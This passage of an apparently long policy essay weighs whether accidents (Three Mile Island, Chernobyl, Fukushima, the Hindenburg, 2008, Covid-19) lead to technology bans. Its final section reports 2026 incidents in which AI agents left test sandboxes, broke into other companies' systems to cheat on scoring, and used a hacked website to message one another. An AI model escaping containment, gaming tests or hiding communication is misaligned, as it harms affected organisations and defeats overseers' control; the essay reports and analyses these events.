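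Poberejsky and Gex disagree. Replying to the later article by Hultman and Koomey (2013), they stress that most cancellations came after the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities abandoned 32 partly built reactors between 1980 and 1984, but only three before 1979. They also construct a "synthetic" United States, a weighted mixture of other countries chosen to resemble the real one before the accident, and track it through the years that followed. They conclude that without the accident the country might have about 200 more reactors today.

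This method attributes to the accident the effects of anything else that happened to the United States at about the same time but not to the countries in the mixture. The 1978 law is one such event, and the size of the American surplus may be another. The 32 reactors were also abandoned in the years when interest rates were highest and the surplus was largest. An estimate of 200 is therefore probably much too high. However, the effects of costs and public alarm are hard to separate. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) links environmentalist politics in American states to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants, which suggests that local opposition helped make reactors expensive. Overall, the evidence suggests that Three Mile Island helped kill reactors that utilities were already building and made it harder for the industry to recover, but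 that the boom in orders had ended about five years before the accident.

### Comparing countries after Chernobyl

The economist Csereklyei tried to isolate the effect of accidents by comparing how much reactor capacity 31 countries began to build each year from 1965 to 2009. She allowed for each country's energy use, its lasting characteristics and how much it had begun to build the year before. She found that Three Mile Island had no detectable effect worldwide, but estimated that countries would have started building 82 per cent more capacity a year without Chernobyl. When she also allowed for a general downward trend, that estimate fell by about a third.

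Even the lower figure may overstate the effect of accidents. Csereklyei did not know how long an accident's effect lasts, so for each country she ran 30,504 regressions, trying every combination of durations for three accidents, and kept the one that fitted best. This method tends to pick out years when construction happened to be low, which makes an accident's effect look larger. It also produced some results she considered implausible, such as a little-known Swiss accident in 1969 having a lasting effect on China.

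She estimates that Chernobyl's negative effect ended in China in 1995, India in 1999 and South Korea in 2005. It lasted until the end of her data in Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Mexico and South Africa, although France by then had nearly all the nuclear capacity it could use. She found no negative effect in Japan.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, used a simpler design. They took the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and compared the yearly growth in each country's number of working reactors before and after 1986:

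growth in reactors = β × (1 after Chernobyl, 0 before) + the country's own average + other factors

The coefficient β measures the change in growth after the accident. The estimated fall is 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year, depending on which other factors the model includes. It is 0.7 to 1.2 in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, and 0 to 0.3 in the other 19.

This design is weak because every country lived through Chernobyl, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. β therefore includes the effects of everything else that changed after 1986, such as the collapse in oil prices and the spread of cheap gas plants. Reactors also take at least five years to build, so the number that open in a given year depends on decisions made long before. The United States, which had 90 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, would soon have run out of new ones even without Chernobyl,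 because its utilities had stopped ordering them in the 1970s. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the fall in reactor openings in democracies to longer construction delays. Such delays could have reduced openings quickly, but they would not explain why American utilities had stopped ordering reactors.

Makarin and colleagues are more convincing on how people used the accident. They found that, relative to other firms, American fossil-fuel companies gave about 40 per cent more to congressional campaigns in the election cycle of the accident, although the statistical evidence for this increase is weak. The link between donations and votes is clearer. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of Congress who received more fossil-fuel money were more likely to vote against nuclear power, especially on close votes and on bills that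 directly affected nuclear investment. Newspapers that depended more on fossil-fuel advertising also printed more articles against nuclear power.

After Chernobyl, British Labour members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to make many more speeches against nuclear power than their colleagues did. They did not talk more about hospitals, clean water or other public health issues, so a general concern for safety is an unlikely explanation. The accident had given the coal industry and its workers an argument against a competitor, and they used it. This is accident leveraging by people who already had money, organisation and a commercial reason to want the ban. Campaigners for a ban on AI would need allies with comparable resources.

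### Deaths caused by the response

When Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, power companies replaced most of the lost electricity by burning more coal and importing more power. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost to society at about 12 billion dollars a year. Most of this was the value of lives lost to air pollution, with about 1,100 deaths a year according to the version of the paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020).

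These figures are often repeated, but in the final version of their paper, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) lowered their estimate of the cost to between 3 and 8 billion euros a year, still mostly from deaths. If they valued a life at roughly the same amount as before, this implies some hundreds of deaths a year rather than 1,100. They add that the closures would seem worthwhile only to a government that greatly exaggerated how likely a nuclear accident was or how much it would cost.

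After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and utilities replaced their output with imported fuel. Electricity prices rose, and people heated their homes less. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 in the 21 cities they studied. They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident itself. That comparison depends on whether one counts the deaths that followed the evacuation as part of the accident.

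The estimates for the whole world are much larger and much less reliable. Makarin and colleagues multiply their lowest estimate for all countries by the number of countries and the number of years since Chernobyl:

0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 missing nuclear plants

They then estimate that each plant would have saved about 816,000 years of life by reducing air pollution, or roughly 318 million years in total. They warn against taking this literally. The estimate assumes that countries would have kept adding reactors at the same pace for 38 years, and it uses pollution data that begin only in 2001. It also leaves out the harm from any meltdowns that the slowdown prevented.

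The slowdown may even have made the remaining reactors more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl the average reactor in a democracy became nearly four years older relative to reactors elsewhere, because operators kept old plants running instead of replacing them. Older plants with early designs have more accidents. The last step from an accident to lower risk can therefore fail, because a response that restricts a technology may not reduce the danger from it.

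Anyone who thinks a limited accident might do more good than harm has to count these deaths as well. Three Mile Island injured nobody, but if it was responsible for even a few of America's cancelled reactors, and coal plants ran in their place, then the reaction to it killed people. An AI ban would do similar harm if it delayed medicines or other benefits. Someone who causes an accident to provoke a ban cannot dismiss this harm as somebody else's doing, because they wanted that reaction. The harm also matters to campaigners who had no part in the accident, because pressing for a bad policy afterwards can create new victims.

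### The Hindenburg

The Hindenburg, a German passenger airship filled with hydrogen, caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937. Thirty-six people died, and newsreel cameras filmed the fire. No airship carried paying passengers across the Atlantic again.

Airships were already in decline, however. The British government had given up on them after the R101 crash killed 48 people in 1930, and the US Navy had lost two large airships in 1933 and 1935. Aeroplanes were faster and improving quickly. Pan American was flying passengers across the Pacific by 1936 and began regular flights with passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. Without the fire, Germany might have run its airships for a few more years, but it is hard to imagine them surviving competition from post-war airliners.

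The claim that the disaster ended airship development is also too strong. Germany completed another large airship in 1938, and the US Navy used smaller helium airships throughout the Second World War. The disaster ended only a passenger service that had few years left. This makes the Hindenburg a poor precedent for AI, which is attracting more investment every year.

### The return of nuclear power

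Cappelen and colleagues find it incredible that nobody has built an American nuclear plant "from scratch" since 1979. This is true only if a plant means a new site. Georgia Power and its partners built two new reactors at Vogtle, a Georgia site that already had two, and these entered service in July 2023 and April 2024. The claim is misleading as evidence that Americans still refuse to build reactors.

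Vogtle also shows how much costs matter. Makarin and colleagues report that the estimated cost of the two reactors rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and that work continued only because the federal government promised support. In 2017, two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a pair of similar reactors after delays and overruns. These projects gave investors good reason to avoid nuclear power, regardless of any concern about accidents like Three Mile Island.

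Some governments and companies have since reversed earlier closures. In 2025 US regulators allowed the owner of Palisades, a Michigan plant that had closed in 2022, to return it to operating status. That May, Belgium's parliament repealed the country's 2003 nuclear phase-out law. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power, which had run the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident.

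The reactor next to the damaged one at Three Mile Island returned to service in 1985 and, according to Physics Today, supplied more than 800,000 homes before it closed in 2019. In 2024 its owner announced that it would restart the reactor and sell the electricity to Microsoft for its data centres.

Public opinion has recovered as well. Makarin and colleagues cite Gallup polls in which American support for nuclear energy fell from 62 per cent in 2010 to 44 per cent in 2016. In 2025 Gallup found it back at 61 per cent. Germany's reactors remain closed, however, and Taiwan shut its last one in May 2025. The responses that have ended lasted about ten to forty years. A pause of that length would be long enough for Sterri and Skjelbred but far too short for Cappelen and colleagues.

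### Size, attribution and fixability

Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is most likely to promote a ban if it is large, clearly attributable and hard to fix. The four accidents fit this description poorly.

| Accident | Size | Was the technology clearly to blame? | Could engineers fix the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | No known deaths | Yes, with operator error | Yes: better valves, control panels and training |
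| Chernobyl | Dozens of early deaths, perhaps thousands later | Yes, with operator error | Largely: engineers modified the other reactors of this type |
| Fukushima | No immediate radiation deaths, but a mass evacuation | Partly, since a tsunami started it | Yes: higher ground and a higher sea wall |
| Hindenburg | 36 deaths | Yes | Yes, with helium, though the United States would not sell it to Germany |

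Size is the best of the three guides, because Chernobyl was by far the worst nuclear accident and had the widest effect. Yet Three Mile Island strongly affected American opinion without killing anyone, and Fukushima led Germany to close reactors on the other side of the world. Whether the problem could be fixed seems to have mattered least. Poberejsky and Gex point out that the Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima and faced waves of similar height, shut down safely because it stood higher and had a 14.7-metre wall. Germany closed reactors anyway, although they were not at risk from tsunamis.

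One explanation is that people judge nuclear power by the kind of risk it poses rather than by the number of deaths. Csereklyei cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found in 1987 that the public regarded its risks as dreaded, unknown, uncontrollable and likely to affect future generations. Trust also affects how people judge it. Koomey and Hultman observe that the American industry had assured the public that an accident like Three Mile Island could not happen, so the accident damaged its credibility whether or not the valve was fixed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly finds that people came to associate Chernobyl and Fukushima with corruption, secrecy and decisions left to too few people. An AI company that had promised its systems were safe could lose trust in the same way, even if its engineers fixed the fault within a day.

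The three features also leave out whether people have an alternative. Countries that gave up reactors could burn coal and gas, and travellers who gave up airships could soon fly in aeroplanes. Drivers have no equally convenient replacement for cars, which may be why over a million road deaths a year have not led to a ban. If governments banned only AI more powerful than today's, people could keep using existing systems. That might make a ban acceptable, but only as long as nobody expected the banned systems to be much more useful.

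## The 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19

Chernobyl led several countries to stop building reactors, although it killed only dozens of people at first and perhaps thousands later. Two more recent disasters did far more damage. In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the slump that followed, American employers cut nearly nine million jobs and US unemployment reached 10 per cent. Governments have reported about seven million deaths from Covid-19 to the World Health Organization, which estimates that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

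Neither disaster led to a lasting international ban on an activity that people blamed for it. Banks still trade derivatives and bundle mortgages into securities, and laboratories still alter dangerous viruses. Most people blamed the financial industry for the 2008 crisis, but their economies could not do without it, and governments never agreed on what to blame for Covid-19.

### Risk that builds up unnoticed

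Vredenburgh uses financial crises to illustrate the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines a decisive risk as the risk of one abrupt and enormous event, such as a superintelligent system using the world's resources for its own ends. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that don't threaten humanity individually but together weaken the systems people depend on, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

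Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040, in which earlier harms have left the world less able to withstand a blackout it might otherwise have survived. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated videos and news are so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate, and criminals break into home networks through smart refrigerators and mirrors. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People who no longer trust the news or each other riot, governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

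One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that modern societies are far more tightly connected, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads but not that the damage would be permanent, since world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021.

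Vredenburgh uses banks to argue that a system can become fragile without visible signs. Over decades of deregulation, she says, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. Borrowing worked until reserves fell below a tipping point.

A hypothetical example shows how banks' reserves can shrink without anyone noticing. Suppose ten banks each hold $10 million in cash, and one has to pay out $20 million. It uses its own $10 million and borrows the rest from the others. If every bank's cash has fallen to $5 million, that bank has to borrow $15 million, but the other nine hold $45 million, so it still survives. At $2 million each, the ten banks have exactly enough. At $1.9 million each, they have only $19 million, and the bank fails. Reserves can therefore fall by four fifths before the shock causes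 a failure, and only someone tracking the banks' cash would see the danger growing in the meantime.

There was a warning ten years before the crisis. In 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted American hedge fund, nearly collapsed. At the urging of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen financial firms put in about $3.6 billion. The markets calmed down, and the rescue made the financial system look sturdier than it was. Two years later Congress passed a law that left most privately negotiated derivatives largely unregulated.

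This is a problem for anyone who hopes for a useful AI accident, because accidents before the tipping point may be too mild to persuade anybody, and the first serious one may be the collapse itself. Vredenburgh makes this claim only about some accumulative risks, and accepts that accidents could still lead to a ban where the risk is decisive. For accumulative risks, she recommends monitoring and testing the whole system. Kasirzadeh similarly proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do, alongside central control of the most advanced AI. She concedes that nobody yet knows which early signals these bodies should look for.

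### Adding up many small decisions

Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model already covers accumulative risk because it spans thousands of years. If fairly weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over several centuries, they would count as powerful enough to destroy it, and humanity would not have reached a technical plateau. They add that a slow process can end suddenly, for example if AI systems gather power gradually before destroying humanity.

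Most of Cappelen and colleagues' reply concerns the precautionary principle. Vredenburgh argued that a government which considers each decision about AI separately will never find one dangerous enough to forbid. Cappelen and colleagues agree that governments are likely to act this way, and add that a cautious Europe could do little if the United States and China carried on developing AI. But they think an ideal decision-maker who applied the principle properly would ban AI development at some point.

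Their first reason is what they call sophisticated choice, which means taking account of how today's decision affects later ones. Another year of development embeds AI deeper in the economy and makes development harder to stop the next year, so the decision to continue carries some of the later years' risk. Their second reason is that a total that keeps growing must eventually cross any fixed limit. Suppose the principle forbids a course of action with more than a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and each year of development adds half a percentage point. No single year's risk comes near the limit, but a government that kept a running total would stop after ten years.

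This shows that the principle can support a ban, but only for someone who can measure the running total. Cappelen and colleagues admit that in practice it is hard to tell when the limit has been reached. They also do not answer Vredenburgh's point about accidents. An ideal government would not need an accident, and an ordinary government waiting for one may not get it in time. Cappelen and colleagues say that AI becomes harder to stop as it spreads, which makes this problem worse, because a late accident would have to overcome much more dependence on AI than an early one.

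### Repairing the banks

By the autumn of 2008, governments could not do without the banks. The United States let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in September, and the panic that followed helped persuade Congress to authorise $700 billion to rescue the financial system. Employers needed credit to pay wages and households needed their deposits, so the scale of the disaster was a reason to keep the banks going.

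Governments did ban a few financial activities. American regulators banned investors from betting against the shares of 799 financial companies, but the ban lasted less than three weeks. The Volcker rule, a more serious ban in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, stops banks from trading for their own profit in many markets, but regulators relaxed it in 2019 and 2020.

The causes of the crisis were also disputed. Congress set up a ten-member commission to explain it, which split six to four along party lines in 2011. The majority blamed weak regulation and reckless management, while one of the dissenters mainly blamed government housing policy. Politicians who accepted that view had a reason to oppose stricter rules for banks.

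Most of the reforms aimed to make banks safer. The main one increased capital, the money that a bank's owners stand to lose before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. Basel III, an international agreement of 2010, raised the basic requirement for the best kind of capital from 2 to 7 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by their riskiness, and regulators later added a surcharge for the largest banks. Central banks also began regular stress tests, which estimate how much each bank would lose in an imagined recession. These are the kind of monitoring that Vredenburgh recommends, since they are meant to find weakness before anything has failed.

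Regulation began to loosen within a decade. In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized American banks from the strictest supervision. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in March 2023, and that July regulators proposed a strict version of the last part of the Basel reforms. According to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), the proposal would have raised capital requirements by up to 20 per cent, and the banks lobbied hard against it.

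In March 2026 regulators replaced it with a proposal to lower capital requirements. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) gives the reductions as 4.8 per cent for the largest banks, 5.2 per cent for the next group and 7.8 per cent for smaller ones. Michael Barr was the only Federal Reserve governor to vote against the proposal. In early December the Fed's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected to finish the Basel rules before the end of the year.

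The banks have asked for a few further changes. For example, the proposal would make them hold capital against a tenth of the unused credit they have promised customers, which they consider unnecessary because they can withdraw that credit at any time. According to Portfolio, the regulators answer that banks might not do so in a crisis. The disagreement is about accumulative risk, because a safeguard that looks adequate for one bank on an ordinary day may fail when every bank needs it at once.

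Regulators have already loosened two other safeguards. In November 2025 they relaxed a rule that limits how much the biggest banks can borrow relative to what they own. According to Infobae's *Las autoridades de Estados Unidos aprueban la reforma de capital* (2026), the change reduces required capital by less than 2 per cent for parent companies and by more for some of their subsidiaries. Critics objected that the bank failures of 2023 were a reason to keep capital requirements high.

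The other safeguard is the stress test. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed voted in September 2026 to average each bank's results over two years and to invite public comment on the scenarios and models every year. Averaging steadies the requirements but delays the response to bad news. If the test would have required a bank to hold an extra 3 per cent in capital one year and 5 per cent the next, the average is only 4 per cent. The annual comments may expose errors in the models, but they give banks more opportunity to argue for an easier test.

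Britain is also loosening its bank capital rules. In November 2026 the Bank of England announced cuts to capital requirements that complete a wider review. According to The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders*, the whole review would allow major banks to lend another £175 billion.

Most of the increase in capital requirements since the crisis remains. After a cut of 5 per cent, a bank that had to hold $100 billion in capital must still hold $95 billion. The regulatory response to 2008 has lasted fairly well. But a capital rule still provides most of its protection after regulators loosen it by a twentieth, whereas a ban on very powerful AI might fail completely if a single developer obtained an exemption.

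### The disputed origin of Covid-19

The first known outbreak of Covid-19 was in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and two activities there came under suspicion. One was the sale of live wild animals at the Huanan market. Many of the earliest known patients had worked or lived near the market, and researchers later found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same stalls. The other was research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which collected and experimented on bat coronaviruses. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market or shown that the institute had the virus before the outbreak.

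American intelligence agencies disagree about how Covid-19 began, and most have low confidence in their conclusions. In 2025 a group of experts advising the WHO found that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it needed. The Chinese government, which had the most to lose from an answer, thus controlled much of the evidence. An AI company that kept the only complete records of an accident would be in a similar position.

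The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 matters for policy because the two explanations call for nearly opposite remedies. If the virus came from a market, governments should restrict the wildlife trade, and may want scientists to collect and study more animal viruses to recognise the next threat. If it came from a laboratory, that research could cause the next pandemic. Someone unsure which explanation is true can reasonably hesitate to adopt either remedy.

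China's government settled on a cause and acted on it. In February 2020, while its officials were still blaming the market, it banned the trade in wild land animals for food. This is the closest the pandemic came to producing a lasting ban, though it applies only in China and does not cover animals kept for fur or medicine. In the United States, public agreement on a cause was not enough to produce a ban. In 2023 about two thirds of Americans told pollsters that the virus had probably come from a laboratory, but scientists and officials remained divided and Congress did not ban the research.

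The uncertainty about Covid-19's origin should have mattered less than it did. Even a 20 per cent chance that research had killed 15 million people would amount to three million expected deaths. The case for stricter laboratory rules also didn't depend on Covid-19. In 2004 the related SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one. But once campaigners made Covid-19 their main argument, the debate shifted from how to run laboratories to what had happened in Wuhan, and defenders of the research could answer that nobody had proved anything.

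### New rules for dangerous research

The most controversial experiments, usually called gain-of-function research, make a virus more infectious or more deadly to study how it might evolve. The United States had paused funding for some of them before the pandemic, after much smaller incidents. In 2014 a government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington, though nobody fell ill. That October the White House cited recent safety incidents when it paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. The incidents were not the only cause, since scientists had been arguing about such experiments for several years. The pause lasted until December 2017.

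These were near-accidents, and they support the suggestion from Cappelen and colleagues that a near-accident can be enough. It helped that everyone agreed laboratories were at fault, which was not the case with Covid-19. The government could also pause a small field of research without much harm to anyone outside it.

The United States was slow to tighten its rules on dangerous research after Covid-19. In 2024 the Biden administration published a stricter system for reviewing dangerous experiments, to take effect in May 2025. By then President Trump was in office, and his administration had declared that the virus came from a laboratory. That month, more than five years after the pandemic began, Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. They missed their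 120-day deadline. The order did not outlaw the research, though Florida had banned it within the state in 2023.

The main international response is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025. It does not ban gain-of-function research. One of its central aims is to get samples of dangerous pathogens to scientists faster so they can develop vaccines and treatments. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have finished an annex on how to share the samples and the resulting products, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*.

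The annex has divided richer and poorer countries. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. A company could then use a sequence from a poorer country, and no one could hold it to a promise to supply vaccines in return. The negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026 and in November were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

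### A ban that comes too late

Two cases cannot show how governments would respond to an AI disaster, but they count against the idea that enough deaths would make up for every other weakness in the case for a ban. Covid-19 killed far more people than any accident Cappelen and colleagues would call non-catastrophic, but the deaths did not settle who was responsible. A clear culprit would not have been enough either. In 2008 governments rescued the banks, even though the banks were much easier to identify than the source of a virus.

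If AI becomes as hard to remove as banking, a late ban could also be dangerous. The failure of one investment bank turned a serious crisis into a panic. Similarly, governments that suddenly switched off the AI systems running their power grids and hospitals might cause the collapse they were trying to prevent. The ban Cappelen and colleagues have in mind could avoid this if it stopped only the development of more powerful systems and left existing ones running. But where risk is accumulative, the existing systems are part of the danger.

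A ban also requires governments that can still cooperate. In Kasirzadeh's story, the blackout soon destroys that ability, just when the danger has become obvious to everyone. Covid-19 left nearly every government in place, able to communicate and to negotiate through the World Health Organization. Almost seven years after the outbreak, they still have not finished a pandemic agreement, even though it would not ban anything.

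## The AI security incidents of 2026

The cause of the AI security incidents of 2026 was clear without years of investigation. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. (An agent is an AI system that can carry out a long series of actions, such as writing and running programs, with little human direction.) OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack, and they left the isolated network where the test was supposed to take place. No event so far has come closer to testing the hope that a limited accident could lead governments to restrict AI.

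### The attacks and the damage

OpenAI said the agents were trying to cheat on the test, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Branch (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that nobody noticed for days, and that OpenAI had chosen to run the test without safeguards that might have contained the agents. The agents also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

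Other incidents soon came to light. On 30 July Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, reported that its models had three times left their test environments and gained access to other organisations' systems. In September the public learned that OpenAI agents had hacked a German website in May and used it as a message board for one another. Irwin (2026) notes in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks without disclosing it.

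The victims were the organisations whose systems the agents entered and the people who had to investigate and repair those systems. There were no known deaths or injuries. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, asking the court to forbid further unauthorised access but not seeking damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI called the lawsuit meritless but accepted that the breach was serious.

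These were accidents, because neither company meant its models to enter other people's systems, but they were very small. It is harder to say whether the Hugging Face attack was also a near-accident, since that depends on how close it came to serious harm. Agents that could break into one company might well have broken into a more important one. But if METR is right, they were looking for information about a test, and there is no sign in the public accounts that they nearly cut off anyone's electricity or water. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, placed the serious danger in the future. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, he feared that a swarm of runaway models might take over the internet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cappelen and colleagues think a near-accident might be enough for a ban if the danger had plainly been high,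 but in July it was plain mainly to people already thinking about what the next models could do.

### The response up to December 2026

The companies acted first. In August OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run. Anthropic suspended its riskier training for several weeks. Neither company stopped developing AI, and on 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the attack, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Irwin describes it as much more capable than earlier models and harder to monitor. After further incidents, OpenAI announced in late September that it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in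 internal tests.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him that development should slow down. Kommersant adds that Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until after 2026 for safety reasons. It also says that American antitrust law might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as collusion.

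Congress quickly produced proposals but passed no laws. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). The same month, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI and held a hearing on "rogue AI", at which Altman declined to appear.

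By early December Congress had three more detailed bills to consider, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast new models' capabilities grow. It was the only one with a Republican sponsor.

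President Trump preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess the safety of AI systems. The White House later gave developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", largely because he feared China would gain an advantage. That month the two countries agreed to open a channel for discussing AI incidents and to begin a dialogue on advanced AI, but neither agreed to limit what it would build.

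No government banned research into more powerful AI in the five months after the attack. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that American legislators had not even agreed on the main ideas for a law. Sterri and Skjelbred count temporary moratoria as bans, so they could cite the company pauses, but each company could end its own pause at any time.

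### What the incidents caused

The Hugging Face attack clearly caused some of this. Hawley's investigation and the lawsuit were about the attack, and OpenAI's August pause was part of its effort to improve its controls afterwards. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited OpenAI's disclosure as a reason for introducing their "kill switch" bill, but they also cited the administration's earlier use of export controls to restrain two of Anthropic's models.

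Other responses had several causes. Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* suggests that senators were also reacting to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned that week and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) attributes Amodei's essay to warnings from Coxon and other current and former employees. They might have spoken out without the attack, though probably to a smaller audience. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The events of July did not cause that behavior, though they may have made the company stricter about it.

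Some of the policies predated the attack, and the incidents gave the politicians who already wanted them a better argument. FedScoop reports that Trump had asked developers for voluntary commitments in a June executive order, so the September accord continued an existing approach. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had introduced a bill on frontier models also in June, used the attack to argue for giving more resources to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates such models. Representative Lori Trahan used Anthropic's disclosures to urge Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, which she had written with Obernolte.

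Some of them also seem to have come to want more. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting her bill to include wider incident reporting and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Hashim and colleagues consider it remarkable that none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. A new House caucus on AI safety also plans to quickly investigate the causes of future incidents and advise Congress on how to respond, which would be useful groundwork for accident leveraging.

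The incidents do not explain everything that happened in November. The Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But the question combined AI with data centres, and people can object to a data centre's demand for electricity and water without having any opinion about rogue agents. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. A spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia then gave Congress a separate reason to distrust the industry and to tighten controls on selling chips to China.

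### Polls before and after

Americans were uneasy about AI before the attack. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* describes a 2025 poll in which 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if that slowed progress. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development and that 63 per cent were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier.

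Pollsters asked Americans about AI again in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Politico poll that The Blaze describes, 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers a survey from the same week in which most people feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people. However, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

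These polls do not show how much the attack changed people's minds, because the questions were different. Fewer people called AI development too fast in 2026 than had asked for care in 2025, but that hardly means they had become less worried. The September surveys came within days of Coxon's resignation or Amodei's essay, which would also have affected the answers.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a better comparison. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Three years is too long to isolate the effect of one summer. Still, if the incidents had alarmed everyone, the figure for conservatives should have risen too. Conservatives may have been following a president who opposed slowing AI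 down.

On this evidence, the incidents probably did less to create public worry than to make politicians act on worry that already existed.

### Conditions for a successful warning shot

A warning shot is likely to lead to effective action only if it meets several conditions. The incidents of 2026 met some of these conditions much better than others.

| Condition | Did the incidents meet it? |
|---|---|
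| It actually happens | Yes, several times |
| It comes early enough for people to act | Probably, if governments act quickly |
| People feel its effects | Hardly |
| It is sudden | Partly: one large shock, then a series of smaller ones |
| It is unexpected | Yes for many politicians, no for specialists |
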